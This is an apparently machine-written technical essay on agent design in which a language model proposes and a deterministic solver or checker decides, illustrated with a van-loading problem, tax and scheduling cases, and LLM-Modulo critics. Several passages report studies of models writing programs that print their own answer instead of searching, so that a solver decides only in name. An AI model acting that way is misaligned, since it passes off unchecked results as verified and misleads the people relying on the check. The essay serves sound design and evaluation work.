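# Keeping language models advisory in tool-using agents: what a model may propose and what a solver must decide

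## What it means for a model to propose and a solver to decide

A language model is a program trained to produce text. Builders turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are other programs the model can request, such as a database query, a route planner or a calculator. Some tools are solvers in the broad sense of deterministic programs that compute or decide a result, such as optimizers, simulators, rule engines and proof checkers.

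A language model can handle a request in ordinary words, but its reasoning, however good, comes without a guarantee. A solver can give a guarantee, but only for a problem in formal notation, which few people can write. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial on combining the two, uses the example of a fair school timetable, which anyone can describe but hardly anyone can define in formal constraints. The tutorial divides the work by the principle "let the LLM propose, let the solver check", where LLM stands for large language model.

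A small loading problem is enough to show what that involves. A van carries 1,000 kg. Pallet A weighs 600 kg and is worth 30. Pallets B and C weigh 500 kg each and are worth 24 each. Pallet D weighs 400 kg and is worth 15. Which pallets should go in the van, if the load is to be worth as much as possible? Four pallets allow sixteen loads, counting the empty van. Any three pallets weigh at least 1,400 kg, and A with B or with C weighs 1,100 kg, which leaves these:

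| Load | Weight (kg) | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| B + C | 1,000 | 48 |
| A + D | 1,000 | 45 |
| B + D | 900 | 39 |
| C + D | 900 | 39 |
| A | 600 | 30 |
| B | 500 | 24 |
| C | 500 | 24 |
| D | 400 | 15 |

Pallets B and C are worth 48 together, 3 more than the runner-up, A and D, at 45. Someone working quickly might still choose A and D, because A has the highest worth per kilogram (0.050, against 0.048 for B and C) and only D fits once A is loaded.

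### The tool-calling loop

A model can only write a request to run a solver, and the harness, the ordinary code around the model, acts on that request. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the application specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model chooses when and how to call them. For the van, one pass through the loop goes like this.

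1. The dispatcher sends a request that lists the pallets and asks for the most valuable load.
2. The harness gives the model the request and a tool description: a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types.
3. The model replies with a proposed call.
4. The harness checks the call.
5. The harness executes it, which means running the solver on the arguments.
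6. The solver's result (optimal, B and C, worth 48) goes back into the conversation.
7. The model writes the answer for the dispatcher, or proposes another call and the loop goes round again.

The proposed call is a short piece of structured text:

```
{"name": "best_load",
 "arguments": {
   "capacity_kg": 1000,
   "pallets": [
     {"id": "A", "weight_kg": 600, "worth": 30},
     {"id": "B", "weight_kg": 500, "worth": 24},
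     {"id": "C", "weight_kg": 500, "worth": 24},
     {"id": "D", "weight_kg": 400, "worth": 15}]}}
```

The model receives the tool description and later the result, but never the code that connects them.

The check in step 4 is easy to leave out. Anthropic's outline of the loop and the five-step outline in OpenAI's *Function calling* both go straight from receiving a call to running it. OpenAI does recommend a strict mode, which makes calls conform to the schema. That catches a missing weight or a word where a number belongs, but it doesn't catch a weight of 6 kg for pallet A where 600 was meant, because both are valid numbers. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Tools* (2026) requires servers, the programs that offer the tools, to validate all tool inputs. A failed check need not end the run. Under the protocol, an out-of-range value counts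 as an error that a model can often repair, and the harness should pass the error message back so that the model can try again.

*MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) describes a system that applies this while the model is still writing the problem. The model builds a constraint problem one item at a time, and the server validates each addition or replacement. If an item is invalid, the server leaves the problem unchanged and returns an error message. In a session reproduced in Szeider's tutorial, a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The model writes the constraints in MiniZinc, a language for stating such problems, and calls the solver. The solver returns a tour of 1,564 km, flagged as optimal, and the model lists the route city by city.

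### Whose value the system uses

A component has authority over a value if the system uses that component's value whenever another component's value differs. The solver seems to have this authority in the Austrian session, but the session can't confirm it because the model's and solver's values never differed.

Suppose the model's draft lists A and D, and the solver returns B and C. The loading sheet in the warehouse shows which component has authority over the load. If the sheet lists B and C, the solver has authority and the model is a non-authoritative advisor, a component whose suggestions take effect only after another component accepts them under its own rules. If the sheet lists A and D, the solver was the advisor, even if the architecture diagram shows it making the decision.

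A developer can easily let the model decide the final answer by accident. This happens when the harness pastes the solver's result into the conversation and prints whatever the model writes next. In OpenAI's interface, the model may not even call the solver, because the default setting allows zero, one or several calls. A developer has to change that setting to force a call.

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tested which source models trust when nobody has told them which to prefer. It gave four fairly small models, of 4 to 35 billion parameters, 576 conflicts between sensor data and a user's statement, all constructed so that the sensor was right. In a typical case, a smartwatch records the motion of walking while its wearer reports sitting at a desk. On the activity-recognition tasks, the models, including the larger ones, sided with the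 user 88.8% to 100% of the time. These rates probably do not transfer to solvers, because raw motion data is hard for a model to interpret and a solver's answer such as "B and C, worth 48" is not. More generally, when a builder leaves the ranking of sources to the model, the model will still favor some over others, and its ranking may be the reverse of what the builder intended.

The usual remedy is to put the decision to accept in a separate component. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. It distinguishes generating a verdict from authorizing it, and places a small controller between the model's proposal and the system's commitment. The controller may also decline to commit, leaving the application to ask a person or look for more evidence. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from computer security in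 *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They hold that the planning model is not an inherently trusted decision-maker, so the system should judge each call when it happens rather than trust the agent once at the start. The model must still make some judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a design for agents that revise themselves, in which a model reviews questions of meaning that no mechanical test can settle but cannot approve a change that a deterministic check has rejected.

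The model is sometimes right when the solver is wrong. The dispatcher may have mentioned that the customer needs pallet A today. If that fact never reached the solver, the right load is A and D, not the solver's choice of B and C. The solver can correct its answer and keep its authority if "A must travel" is added to the problem as a constraint. The harness can compare the constraint with the dispatcher's message, and the solver runs again and returns A and D, worth 45. The model would have picked the same pallets by overruling the solver, but this way the reason is recorded and can be checked, and the solver has confirmed that D is the best pallet to send with A.

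A harder problem is that a solver can end up deciding in name only. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 cases in which a reasoning model had to translate a puzzle, schedule or plan into a program and leave the search for a solution to that program. In 85% of the cases, the model did at least some of the solving in its reasoning trace, the text it writes before the program. This effort was usually wasted, because the program then searched from scratch. But 9% of the programs that ran used the trace's answer in some way. Some fixed parts of it in advance, some searched in an order chosen to reach it, and 47 printed it without searching.

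These 47 programs are hard to tell from the rest without reading their code. When the trace had the right answer, every program that printed it passed the output test. When the trace was wrong, none of the 19 printing programs was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. Forty of the 47 came from one model on one set of problems, so the frequency is weak evidence about other systems. The same failure could occur wherever a model writes the program. In the van example, a script whose only line prints "A and D" would run and exit without an error, even though no solver had decided the answer.

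### Three places where a model can change the answer

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the work into formalizing the question, deciding it and narrating the result. The solver only decides, often using values and suggestions from the model. The model can therefore affect the outcome through the formalization, the values and suggestions it supplies, and the narration, even when the solver's verdict is beyond dispute.

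Formalization means translating a request in ordinary language into a problem that a solver can process. The van request becomes a problem of choosing whole pallets to maximize total worth while keeping total weight at or below 1,000 kg. If the model leaves out the word "whole", it poses a different problem, whose best load is all of A plus four fifths of B, worth 49.2. A solver will correctly report that load as optimal for that problem. This error cannot happen with a tool like `best_load`, because a developer wrote the formalization once and the model only fills in the numbers. MCP-Solver leaves the formalization to the model, which makes it far more flexible but exposes it to this kind of error.

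The important distinction among the things a model supplies to a finished formalization is between binding inputs and hints. A binding input is a value that defines the problem, so changing it can change the correct answer. The capacity, the weights and the rule "A must travel" are binding. A hint is meant to change only how the solver searches. The MiniZinc language separates the two. The *Search* chapter of its handbook notes that a search strategy "is not really part of the model", where "model" means the statement of the problem.

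The commercial optimizer Gurobi lets a user supply a starting solution as a hint. According to Gurobi's *Warm Start Options*, the program accepts the solution if it is feasible, tries to repair it if it is not, and discards it if the repair fails. If the user supplied A and D, such a solver would record a load worth 45 and keep searching until it found the one worth 48. If the user supplied A and B, it would find the van 100 kg overweight and either repair the suggestion or discard it. Gurobi also accepts looser hints about the likely values of individual variables, which guide the whole search. Its documentation says that bad hints waste some effort.

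So "try A first" and "A must travel" express nearly the same preference, but the first leaves the best load at 48 while the second lowers it to 45. The difference depends on how the solver treats the value, not on the field's name in the tool description. The comparison also assumes that the solver finishes. If a time limit stops it early, a solver that began from A and D may return A and D, in which case the hint has changed the reported load but not the best one. Any proof that a hint is harmless has to state that the solver runs to completion.

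Finally, narration turns the solver's output into the answer the user reads. The model may write "A and D" even though the solver returned B and C. A subtler error is to misstate the status of a result. MCP-Solver reports whether a run ended with a solution, a finding that no solution exists, a timeout or an error. If the model renders a timeout as "no load fits", it gives the dispatcher a conclusion that the solver never established. Huang and Deng treat this step formally, starting from the premise that a solver's certificate covers only the verdict on a formula, not the sentence written about it.

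### Repeatable and correct are different properties

A deterministic solver returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so one can reproduce a failure, write a regression test, and trace a bad result to the step that caused it. Determinism does not affect whether the output is true, although builders often give it as the reason for trusting the solver over the model. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) makes this limit explicit by defining a deterministic decision function as one that selects the same action for the same context, even if parts of that context are noisy or guessed.

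Suppose the model miscopies pallet A's weight as 500 kg. The solver then finds that A and B fit together and are worth 54, but their real combined weight is 1,100 kg. Rerunning the solver, a natural way to catch a model whose answers vary, won't reveal the error because the solver will find a load worth 54 every time.

Besides being repeatable, a good solver is sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true of the problem it was given. Huang and Deng need two further assumptions to conclude that the user gets a correct answer. The solver must decide its formula correctly, and the formula must be faithful to the question. Some solvers provide evidence for the first assumption by issuing a certificate, a record that a separate and much simpler program can check. For a claimed solution, the check can be as simple as adding the weights of B and C and comparing the total with 1,000. A certificate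 cannot show that the formula is faithful to the question.

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs to solve 100 combinatorial problems and ran the programs on 4,577 instances. When the models stated the problem through the Python interface of OR-Tools, an established solver, and the prompt asked only for correctness, 84% to 89% of the properly formatted solutions passed an independent verifier. When the same models had to write the whole search themselves in plain Python, 61% to 86% passed. Delegating the search helped every model, the weakest most. Because OR-Tools did the searching, most of the remaining errors probably came from the code that the models wrote around it, which a better search could not fix.

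Szeider's tutorial reports a more encouraging result for an agent that writes a constraint program, runs it and revises it based on the output. The agent solved all 101 problems of a benchmark in each of three runs, while the best fixed procedure solved about 70%. Before the test, Szeider clarified 31 ambiguous problem descriptions and corrected 19 of the reference formalizations, so people evidently also find it hard to state a problem faithfully.

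### Where the pattern comes from

Programs that propose freely and check strictly are much older than language models. DENDRAL, which researchers at Stanford began in 1965, generated candidate structures for an unknown molecule and tested each against the molecule's mass spectrum, a method artificial intelligence textbooks call generate and test. In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues built the proof assistant LCF around a small trusted core, the only part of the program able to create a theorem. Users could write any search procedure they liked on top of it. A bad procedure would fail to find a proof, but it could not produce a false theorem unless the core had a fault.

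Language models are a new kind of proposer. *SPL* (2026), a paper on a language for workflows that mix models with deterministic steps, credits LLM+P, a system from April 2023, with pioneering this use of models. In LLM+P, a model translates a planning task into PDDL, the standard notation of automated planning. A classical planner then solves it, and the model puts the plan back into words. SatLM and Logic-LM did much the same for logic problems that year, and the LLM-Modulo framework generalized the idea to models paired with external verifiers. In January 2025, MCP-Solver made solvers available as tools that a model can call during a conversation. In DUPLEX, a robot-planning system from March 2026, a light model writes the planning problem, and the system calls a heavier model, with the solver's diagnostics, only after a failure.

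The pattern lost one of its older protections in LLM+P and its successors. In LCF, the user stated the theorem, and the untrusted procedures only searched for its proof. In the newer systems, the model also writes the statement that the trusted program receives, so even a checker as reliable as Milner's can work on a different problem from the one the user posed.

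## Choosing which decisions to give to the solver

A solver can settle only decisions that someone has stated exactly. This takes work, because someone has to write down the rules, connect the solver, gather its inputs and keep all of it up to date. The work is worthwhile for some decisions and not for others, and a single task often contains both kinds. In a letter to a customer who owes money, for example, a language model can choose the wording, but the amount should come from a database. A builder should therefore break a task into its decisions and ask four questions about each.

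1. Can anyone state exactly what makes an answer right? If not, the decision stays with the model or with a person.
2. Does a reliable solver or checker exist? A solver can find the answer itself. If there is only a checker, the model can propose answers for the checker to accept or reject. With neither, a person has to review the model's answer.
3. What does a wrong answer cost? If the cost is small, the model's own answer may do even where a solver exists.
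4. Must the result be repeatable or auditable? If so, a solver or checker should decide even when mistakes are cheap.

A builder can test whether a problem has an exact statement by trying to write a program that takes a finished answer and returns yes or no. For the van, the program adds up the weights and compares the total with 1,000 kg. "The most valuable load" is also exact, once everyone agrees that value means total worth. "A sensible load" is not exact, because two experienced dispatchers could disagree about the same pallets.

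Checkers are usually easier to get than solvers. With 40 pallets instead of four, the number of possible loads rises from 16 to about 1.1 trillion, but checking whether a given load fits takes at most 40 additions. Whichever program is used must be reliable as well as deterministic. Long use on similar problems is a good reason to trust it, but a certificate is a better reason.

For the cost of errors, a rough sum helps. Let *m* be the chance that the model's direct answer is wrong. Let *s* be the chance that the solver route gives a wrong answer, which is mostly the chance that someone misstated the problem or an input. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong answer, and *c* the extra cost of the solver route per decision. On average the solver route pays when

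(*m* − *s*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong load costs 200, the model picks one 2% of the time, and a tool that a developer wrote and tested goes wrong 0.5% of the time. The tool then saves 3 per load, so it is worth having if it costs less than 3 per load. Now suppose the model writes a new program for every load and misstates the problem 5% of the time. The solver route would then lose 6 per load even if it were free. An average also hides rare disasters, so a builder should look separately at the worst single mistake the system could make.

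An auditor needs to retrace how the rules led from the inputs to the result. A stored copy of the model's answer does not allow this, even if it includes the model's reasoning text. With a solver, the auditor can rerun the decision using the saved inputs, the rules and the same version of the program.

### A tax amount, a delivery plan and the tone of a letter

An income tax might charge nothing on the first 10,000 of income, 20% on the next 30,000 and 40% on anything above that. Someone with an income of 46,000 would owe 6,000 plus 2,400, or 8,400. The solver should calculate this because the rule is exact, a few lines of code can apply it, and the taxpayer or the tax office may ask years later how the figure was calculated. If an expense of 3,000 is deductible, the tax falls to 7,200, but deciding whether it is deductible may take judgment. A model can read the receipt and suggest a category,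 but somebody has to accept that category before the solver, rather than the model, does the arithmetic.

A delivery plan has both exact and inexact requirements. Van capacities, opening hours, travel times and drivers' shifts are exact, but how much each customer will mind a late delivery is not. Twenty stops can be visited in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so an optimizer should find the shortest route. Checking that a given route works only requires following it from stop to stop and adding up the times. A company that only needs a workable plan can therefore let the model propose one and have a checker test it.

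No program can decide whether a letter is firm without being rude, so the model drafts it, and a person approves it if the customer is important enough. But the sum owed, the due date and the customer's name are exact, and should come from the accounts, not the model.

| | Tax amount | Delivery plan | Tone of a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement? | Yes, once the facts are settled | For capacity, times and distance | No |
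| Solver or checker? | Rule engine | Optimizer and route checker | Neither |
| Cost of an error | Penalties, sometimes years later | Late or overloaded vans | Usually a rewrite |
| Repeat or audit? | Yes | Useful in a dispute | Rarely |
| What decides | Solver | Solver, or a checker on the model's proposals | Model or person |

### Proposals and critics in LLM-Modulo

The fullest argument for letting a checker decide on a model's proposals comes from automated planning, the field that builds programs to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans on their own, but were good at guessing plausible ones. They also objected to using a model only to translate problems for a solver. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model guesses candidate plans, and programs called critics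 test them.

1. The user states the problem, with the model's help in filling gaps.
2. The model generates a candidate plan.
3. Modules called reformulators, which may use the model, translate the candidate into the notation of each critic.
4. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics test style and preferences, and may themselves be models.
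5. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
6. The system releases a plan once every hard critic has accepted it, or gives up at a limit on the number of rounds.

The criticism can be a bare rejection, one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. People take no part in this inner loop. Experts help build the critics once for each domain, and users help complete the specification once for each problem.

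Accepted plans are sound because the system releases a plan only if all *n* hard critics accept it. Critic *i* accepts a plan only if condition Cᵢ is true of it, so every released plan meets all the conditions C₁ to Cₙ. This guarantee doesn't depend on where the plan came from. It would hold even if plans were generated at random, though almost none of them would be released.

This approach assumes that the critics test the right things. In the van problem, suppose the model proposes A and B, and a critic that adds up weights rejects the load as 100 kg too heavy. The model then proposes A and D, which weigh exactly 1,000 kg. The critic accepts this load, and the van leaves with goods worth 45 when it could have carried goods worth 48. Every step worked as designed, but the only critic tested whether the load fit, and the dispatcher wanted the most valuable load that would fit.

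Proving that no better load exists can be as hard as finding the best load. A critic that needs less computation can compare a load's value with an upper limit, such as 49.2, the most value the van could carry if the warehouse could split pallets. No load of whole pallets can be worth more than that. A and D reach 91% of this limit and B and C reach 97%, so a critic with a 95% threshold would reject the first load and accept the second without searching through the alternatives.

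A model may also mistranslate the plan for the critic, which may then accept a different plan from the one the system will carry out. The system can avoid this by executing the exact version the critic accepted instead of the original prose.

Completeness, the property of finding a solution whenever one exists, depends on the model. Critics can reject bad plans, but the loop succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a good one. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of success within *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In published results, the success rate rises much more slowly than this as *k* grows.

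Those results are from 2023 and 2024 and are now of historical interest. Kambhampati and colleagues found that about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked when it planned alone on tasks of the kind used in planning competitions. GPT-4 was then the best model in their tests. Adding a plan checker called VAL and up to 15 rounds of feedback raised success to 82% in Blocks World, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement, and to 70% in a logistics domain. Success reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocks World, the same puzzle with the names of its actions and objects disguised, although the names make no difference to ordinary planners.

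Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34% of Blocks World problems and 4% of the disguised ones in a single attempt. At those rates, 15 independent attempts per problem would solve more than 99% and about 48%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but the shortfall is large. It suggests that the model kept failing on the same problems, even with feedback. If so, raising the round limit would help little. A better model would help more, and so might a prompt from the framework's controller that pushes the model toward a different kind of plan.

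In a travel-planning test, the best prompting methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced acceptable plans 0.7% of the time. The loop improved performance about sixfold within ten rounds but still left most requests unsolved.

Replacing the critics with the model's own judgment did not work at the time. In graph coloring, where neighboring points must get different colors, GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own answers than when it kept its first answer. It failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones.

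Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a conventional solver can handle the problem, it may be orders of magnitude more efficient than a loop between a language model and checkers. The loop is useful where checkers exist but no solver covers the whole problem. Kambhampati and colleagues compare it to NASA mission planning, in which people and programs each review a plan from their own perspective and can at best report finding no problems.

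Later results weaken their claim that models cannot plan. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, arrived soon afterward, and by 2025 several did well on everyday scheduling benchmarks without a critic. The agent in Szeider's tutorial that solved all 101 problems in its benchmark used its own proposal-and-revision loop. The soundness argument still holds because it never relied on the model being weak. Completeness has improved along with the models because it depends on them.

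### When translating does worse than answering

The same progress produced the most direct evidence against handing problems to solvers. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models do when they answer a problem directly and when they write a program that finds the answer. Its four benchmarks cover calendar scheduling, trip planning, arranging meetings across a city, and logic grid puzzles. The comparison includes four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini-high and GPT-5) and two non-reasoning models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B).

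Each model attempted the problems by writing the solution itself, by writing a free-form Python program, and by writing a program that called Z3, an established constraint solver. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times. For the three planning benchmarks, the researchers annotated every constraint by hand and counted a plan as correct only if it met all of them.

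Writing a program did worse than answering directly in most of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The abstract gives the number as 15, but the figures in the body of the paper, 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others, add up to 16. Writing a program did consistently worse on trip planning, the hardest benchmark, though it helped Qwen2.5, the weakest model.

Accuracy fell steeply on larger problems for programs too, even though larger problems should have favored translation. In 10 of the 12 combinations that the researchers examined, the Python programs, even with revision, solved the fifth of problems with the most constraints less than half as often as the fifth with the fewest. Translation should have had an advantage because the number of assignments to search can grow much faster than the length of the problem statement. With *n* variables that can each take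 *d* values, there can be up to *dⁿ* assignments, while the length of the statement grows only with *n* + *d*. Ten variables with ten values each can produce ten billion assignments, but the problem can be stated in a page of code.

One likely reason is that each constraint gives the model another chance to make a mistake that no solver can correct, however fast it is. If a model states each constraint correctly 97% of the time, it gets all of them right in 86% of problems with five constraints, but in only 40% of problems with thirty.

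The error analysis fits this explanation. Revision removed most crashes and most failures to find a plan, but wrong plans, which trigger no error message, persisted. Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 examples by hand and found that most semantic errors, including 95% of Qwen3's, came from constraints that the program included but stated wrongly. In one case, the program used 9:16 as a meeting time instead of the requested 9:18. Missing constraints, also cited as a cause in the paper's conclusion, were much rarer in this sample.

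Some programs contained no problem statement. DeepSeek-R1 worked out one itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that printed it, with no constraints and no search. In a hand-labeled sample of 160 reasoning texts, fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about the code. In the rest, the model mostly tried to solve the problem first. Amonkar's later study of 2,000 cases found 47 programs that printed an answer without searching, which indicates that outright copying happens but is uncommon.

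These results are strong evidence against a design in which a model writes a new problem statement for every request and nobody tests it. They are much weaker evidence against a tool such as `best_load`, whose developer wrote the statement once. The results also depend on the notation the model has to write, which evidently matters as much as the quality of the solver. Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, even though the model also had to write the search in Python, probably because models have seen far more ordinary Python in training. Wang and colleagues found the reverse with newer models and OR-Tools, an established solver that helped every model.

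The researchers could tell that direct answers were often right because a program tested them against constraints that people had annotated; they had no other way to know. In a live system, that program would be a hard critic in the sense of LLM-Modulo. The results therefore support letting the model propose a schedule directly and then checking it, where the constraints come from a trustworthy record such as the calendar itself. But if the model has to extract the constraints from a message, the critic will check the schedule against any constraints the model misread, and will accept a meeting at 9:16.

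### A model that gets 49 of 50 right

Models have improved a good deal since that study, and the objection to solvers has grown stronger. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem takes a leading expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighboring fields considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's coding harness Codex with web search and the ability to write and run scripts, got 49 final answers right for an average of under $3 per problem. Without internet access it got 46, as did Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's harness.

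Nobody would build a dedicated solver for each of these problems, because each comes up only once and stating it exactly takes the same expertise that the model provides. By the test above, the model's direct answer is clearly the better choice for a physicist who can tolerate an occasional error.

The agent did use solvers, though. For one problem, about black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, the expected solution starts from a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapts its equations, and then needs a script to solve them numerically. The model decides what to calculate, and deterministic code does the calculation, but no outside component has the authority to reject the result. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can now formalize difficult problems well, whereas Amonkar and colleagues found that weaker models did badly at formalizing much easier ones. It doesn't show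 how often a strong model would misread a casual request from a dispatcher.

The problems also suited a test of final answers. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems with solutions that are easy to verify and hard to guess, and they describe the problems as applications of known techniques to new cases. They converted symbolic answers to numbers because using a model as the judge would have added a source of error. Two of the prompts still did not specify a convention, so the grading key had to allow for the alternatives.

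A correct number can also come from invalid reasoning. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending physics research, makes this point about derivations. Invalid reasoning may not matter for a tax bill or a van load, where people need only the number, but it matters for a result that others will build on.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Szeider had to correct 19 reference formalizations before testing an agent. A checker built on a wrong reference answer consistently rejects correct work. When a strong model's answer differs from a solver's, the builder should find out why before assuming the model is wrong.

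### Mathematics, where checking is strictest

The separation between proposing and accepting is especially clear in mathematics. Like Milner's LCF, Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, accepts a theorem only if each step of the proof follows by its rules, no matter who or what wrote it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release included Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Lean can confirm a proof but cannot supply one that the model never finds, so the completeness limit also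 applies to these much harder problems.

One of the results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function with a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A mathematician who wants to know what the model proved can read those nine lines and rely on Lean to check the proof. This is one of the pattern's largest benefits, but it depends on the statement being short enough for a person to check. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed for the collection as a whole that the formal statements matched the original problems. People must make that comparison themselves because no certificate covers it.

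On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The three papers almost certainly had no complete Lean certificate, because Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, unless the formal version proved something else or took another route. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, quotes a warning from OpenAI's release notes that supports this inference: "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The inference is indirect, but if it is right, the failures were in the part of the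 collection that had not been strictly checked.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but a count taken after one day doesn't reliably show how many errors remain. Builders can learn more from how the error spread. One wrong sign led to three withdrawals because two of the papers used a result that nobody had checked. An agent that feeds each answer into the next step runs the same risk. A check after the first step would have taken less work than withdrawing everything that followed.

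### Whether better models make solvers unnecessary

As models improve, some decisions no longer need the solver. If the model's error rate falls from 2% to 0.1% while the solver route still goes wrong 0.5% of the time because of misstated inputs, the model's direct answer becomes both more accurate and cheaper. A builder who kept the solver only from habit would make the system worse. Low-stakes decisions with no audit requirement will keep moving to the model, so the cost test is worth repeating whenever a new model comes out.

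High accuracy over a set of answers does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. A score of 49 out of 50 doesn't identify the wrong answer, so a person with a single tax bill can't use the score to confirm that the bill is right. Small samples also leave wide margins. At the usual 95% confidence level, one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate from near zero to about 11% on similar problems. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of steps. If each step is 98% accurate, the chance that 35 independent steps are all correct is just under half.

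A solver's guarantee covers only the problem as stated. If 5% of the problems given to a sound solver are misstated, it will give more wrong answers than a model that errs 2% of the time, and each wrong answer will come with a certificate. Saying "the solver guarantees it" about such a system is worse than saying nothing, because people stop checking the answers.

The solver's main advantage is that people can find and remove its remaining errors. A developer can inspect a rule once, test it on known cases and reuse it many times, and the same is true of nine lines of Lean. But each answer that comes directly from a model needs its own review. The solver's advantage is greatest when the same problem recurs with different numbers, as with taxes and van loads, and nearly disappears for a physics problem that comes up once.

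Better models also make it easier to state problems exactly, so a solver can handle more decisions. In mathematics, models now translate proofs into formal code themselves, a change that *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered in November 2026. The work of checking grows in proportion to what the models write, and using them saves effort only if the checking takes less effort than the translation did.

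Where a wrong answer would have serious consequences, a builder can use both the model and the solver. The model answers directly, the solver works on the stated problem, and the harness can hold the result if the two disagree. If their error rates were 2% and 0.5% and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 decisions, and the harness would miss the error only if both gave the same wrong answer. But the errors are rarely independent. If one model reads the dispatcher's message for both the direct answer and the solver's input, a single misreading can produce the same wrong load in both.

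## Deciding who supplies each input

Suppose the dispatcher writes "capacity 1,000" and gives no unit. The tool `best_load` has an argument called `capacity_kg`, so the model has to supply a number in kilograms. If it reads the 1,000 as pounds, it converts the figure to about 454 kg, and the call passes the schema check. Pallets A, B and C are each too heavy for that capacity, so the solver returns pallet D, worth 15, and correctly reports it as the best load. The van leaves with less than a third of the value it could have carried.

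The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the limit is 1,000 pounds but the model enters 1,000 kg, the solver chooses B and C, and the van is overloaded by about 546 kg.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. A careful reader can spot an ambiguous request because its competing readings are in the text. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but leaves out something needed to solve it, and nothing in the text marks the gap. The missing unit is an example. A builder can prepare for such gaps by deciding, before any request arrives, where each value has to come from.

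### An owner for every input

The owner of an input is the source with authority over its value: the user, a trusted record, a calculation, a fixed default or the model. To assign owners, a builder goes through the tool's schema one argument at a time, then adds the inputs that the schema doesn't show, such as rules in the code and the solver's settings. The builder considers a number and its unit separately, because a message can supply one without the other.

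The user should supply what only the user knows, such as which pallet the customer needs today. Facts that existed before the request should come from a record, and anything that follows from other inputs by a fixed rule should be calculated. The model can safely supply hints. It may also copy a value from the dispatcher's message into the call, but the dispatcher is still the source of that value.

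| Input | Owner | If another source disagrees | If the owner has no value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which van, which pallets | User | Show the dispatcher the matching records | Ask |
| Capacity and its unit | Fleet register | Hold the run and ask | Ask for a number and a unit |
| Pallet weights and units | Warehouse scale | Use the scale and report the difference | Weigh the pallet |
| Worth of each pallet | Order system | Use the order system and report the difference | Ask |
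| Pallets that must travel | User | Ask | Assume none, and say so in the answer |
| Weights and capacity in kg | Calculation | Discard the other figure | Stop |
| Pallets stay whole | Fixed default | Ask | Stop: the configuration is incomplete |
| Pallet to try first | Model | Ignore the hint | Run without a hint |

Under this table, "capacity 1,000" cannot be misread as pounds and converted to 454 kg. The harness finds the van in the fleet register and reads 1,000 kg, and the solver returns B and C. If the register has no entry for the van, the harness prompts the dispatcher to choose kilograms or pounds.

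The tool's arguments have to change to match the table. If the model still fills in `capacity_kg`, it can still guess the value. A better tool takes a van's identification number, and the harness looks up the capacity. When a quantity comes from the user, the tool should require the number and unit as separate arguments, with no default unit.

Ordinary code should convert units. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) tested models on calculating how much carbon a soil holds. Six configurations that were nearly perfect in the usual units lost about 22 to 45 percentage points of accuracy when the same quantities were given in other units.

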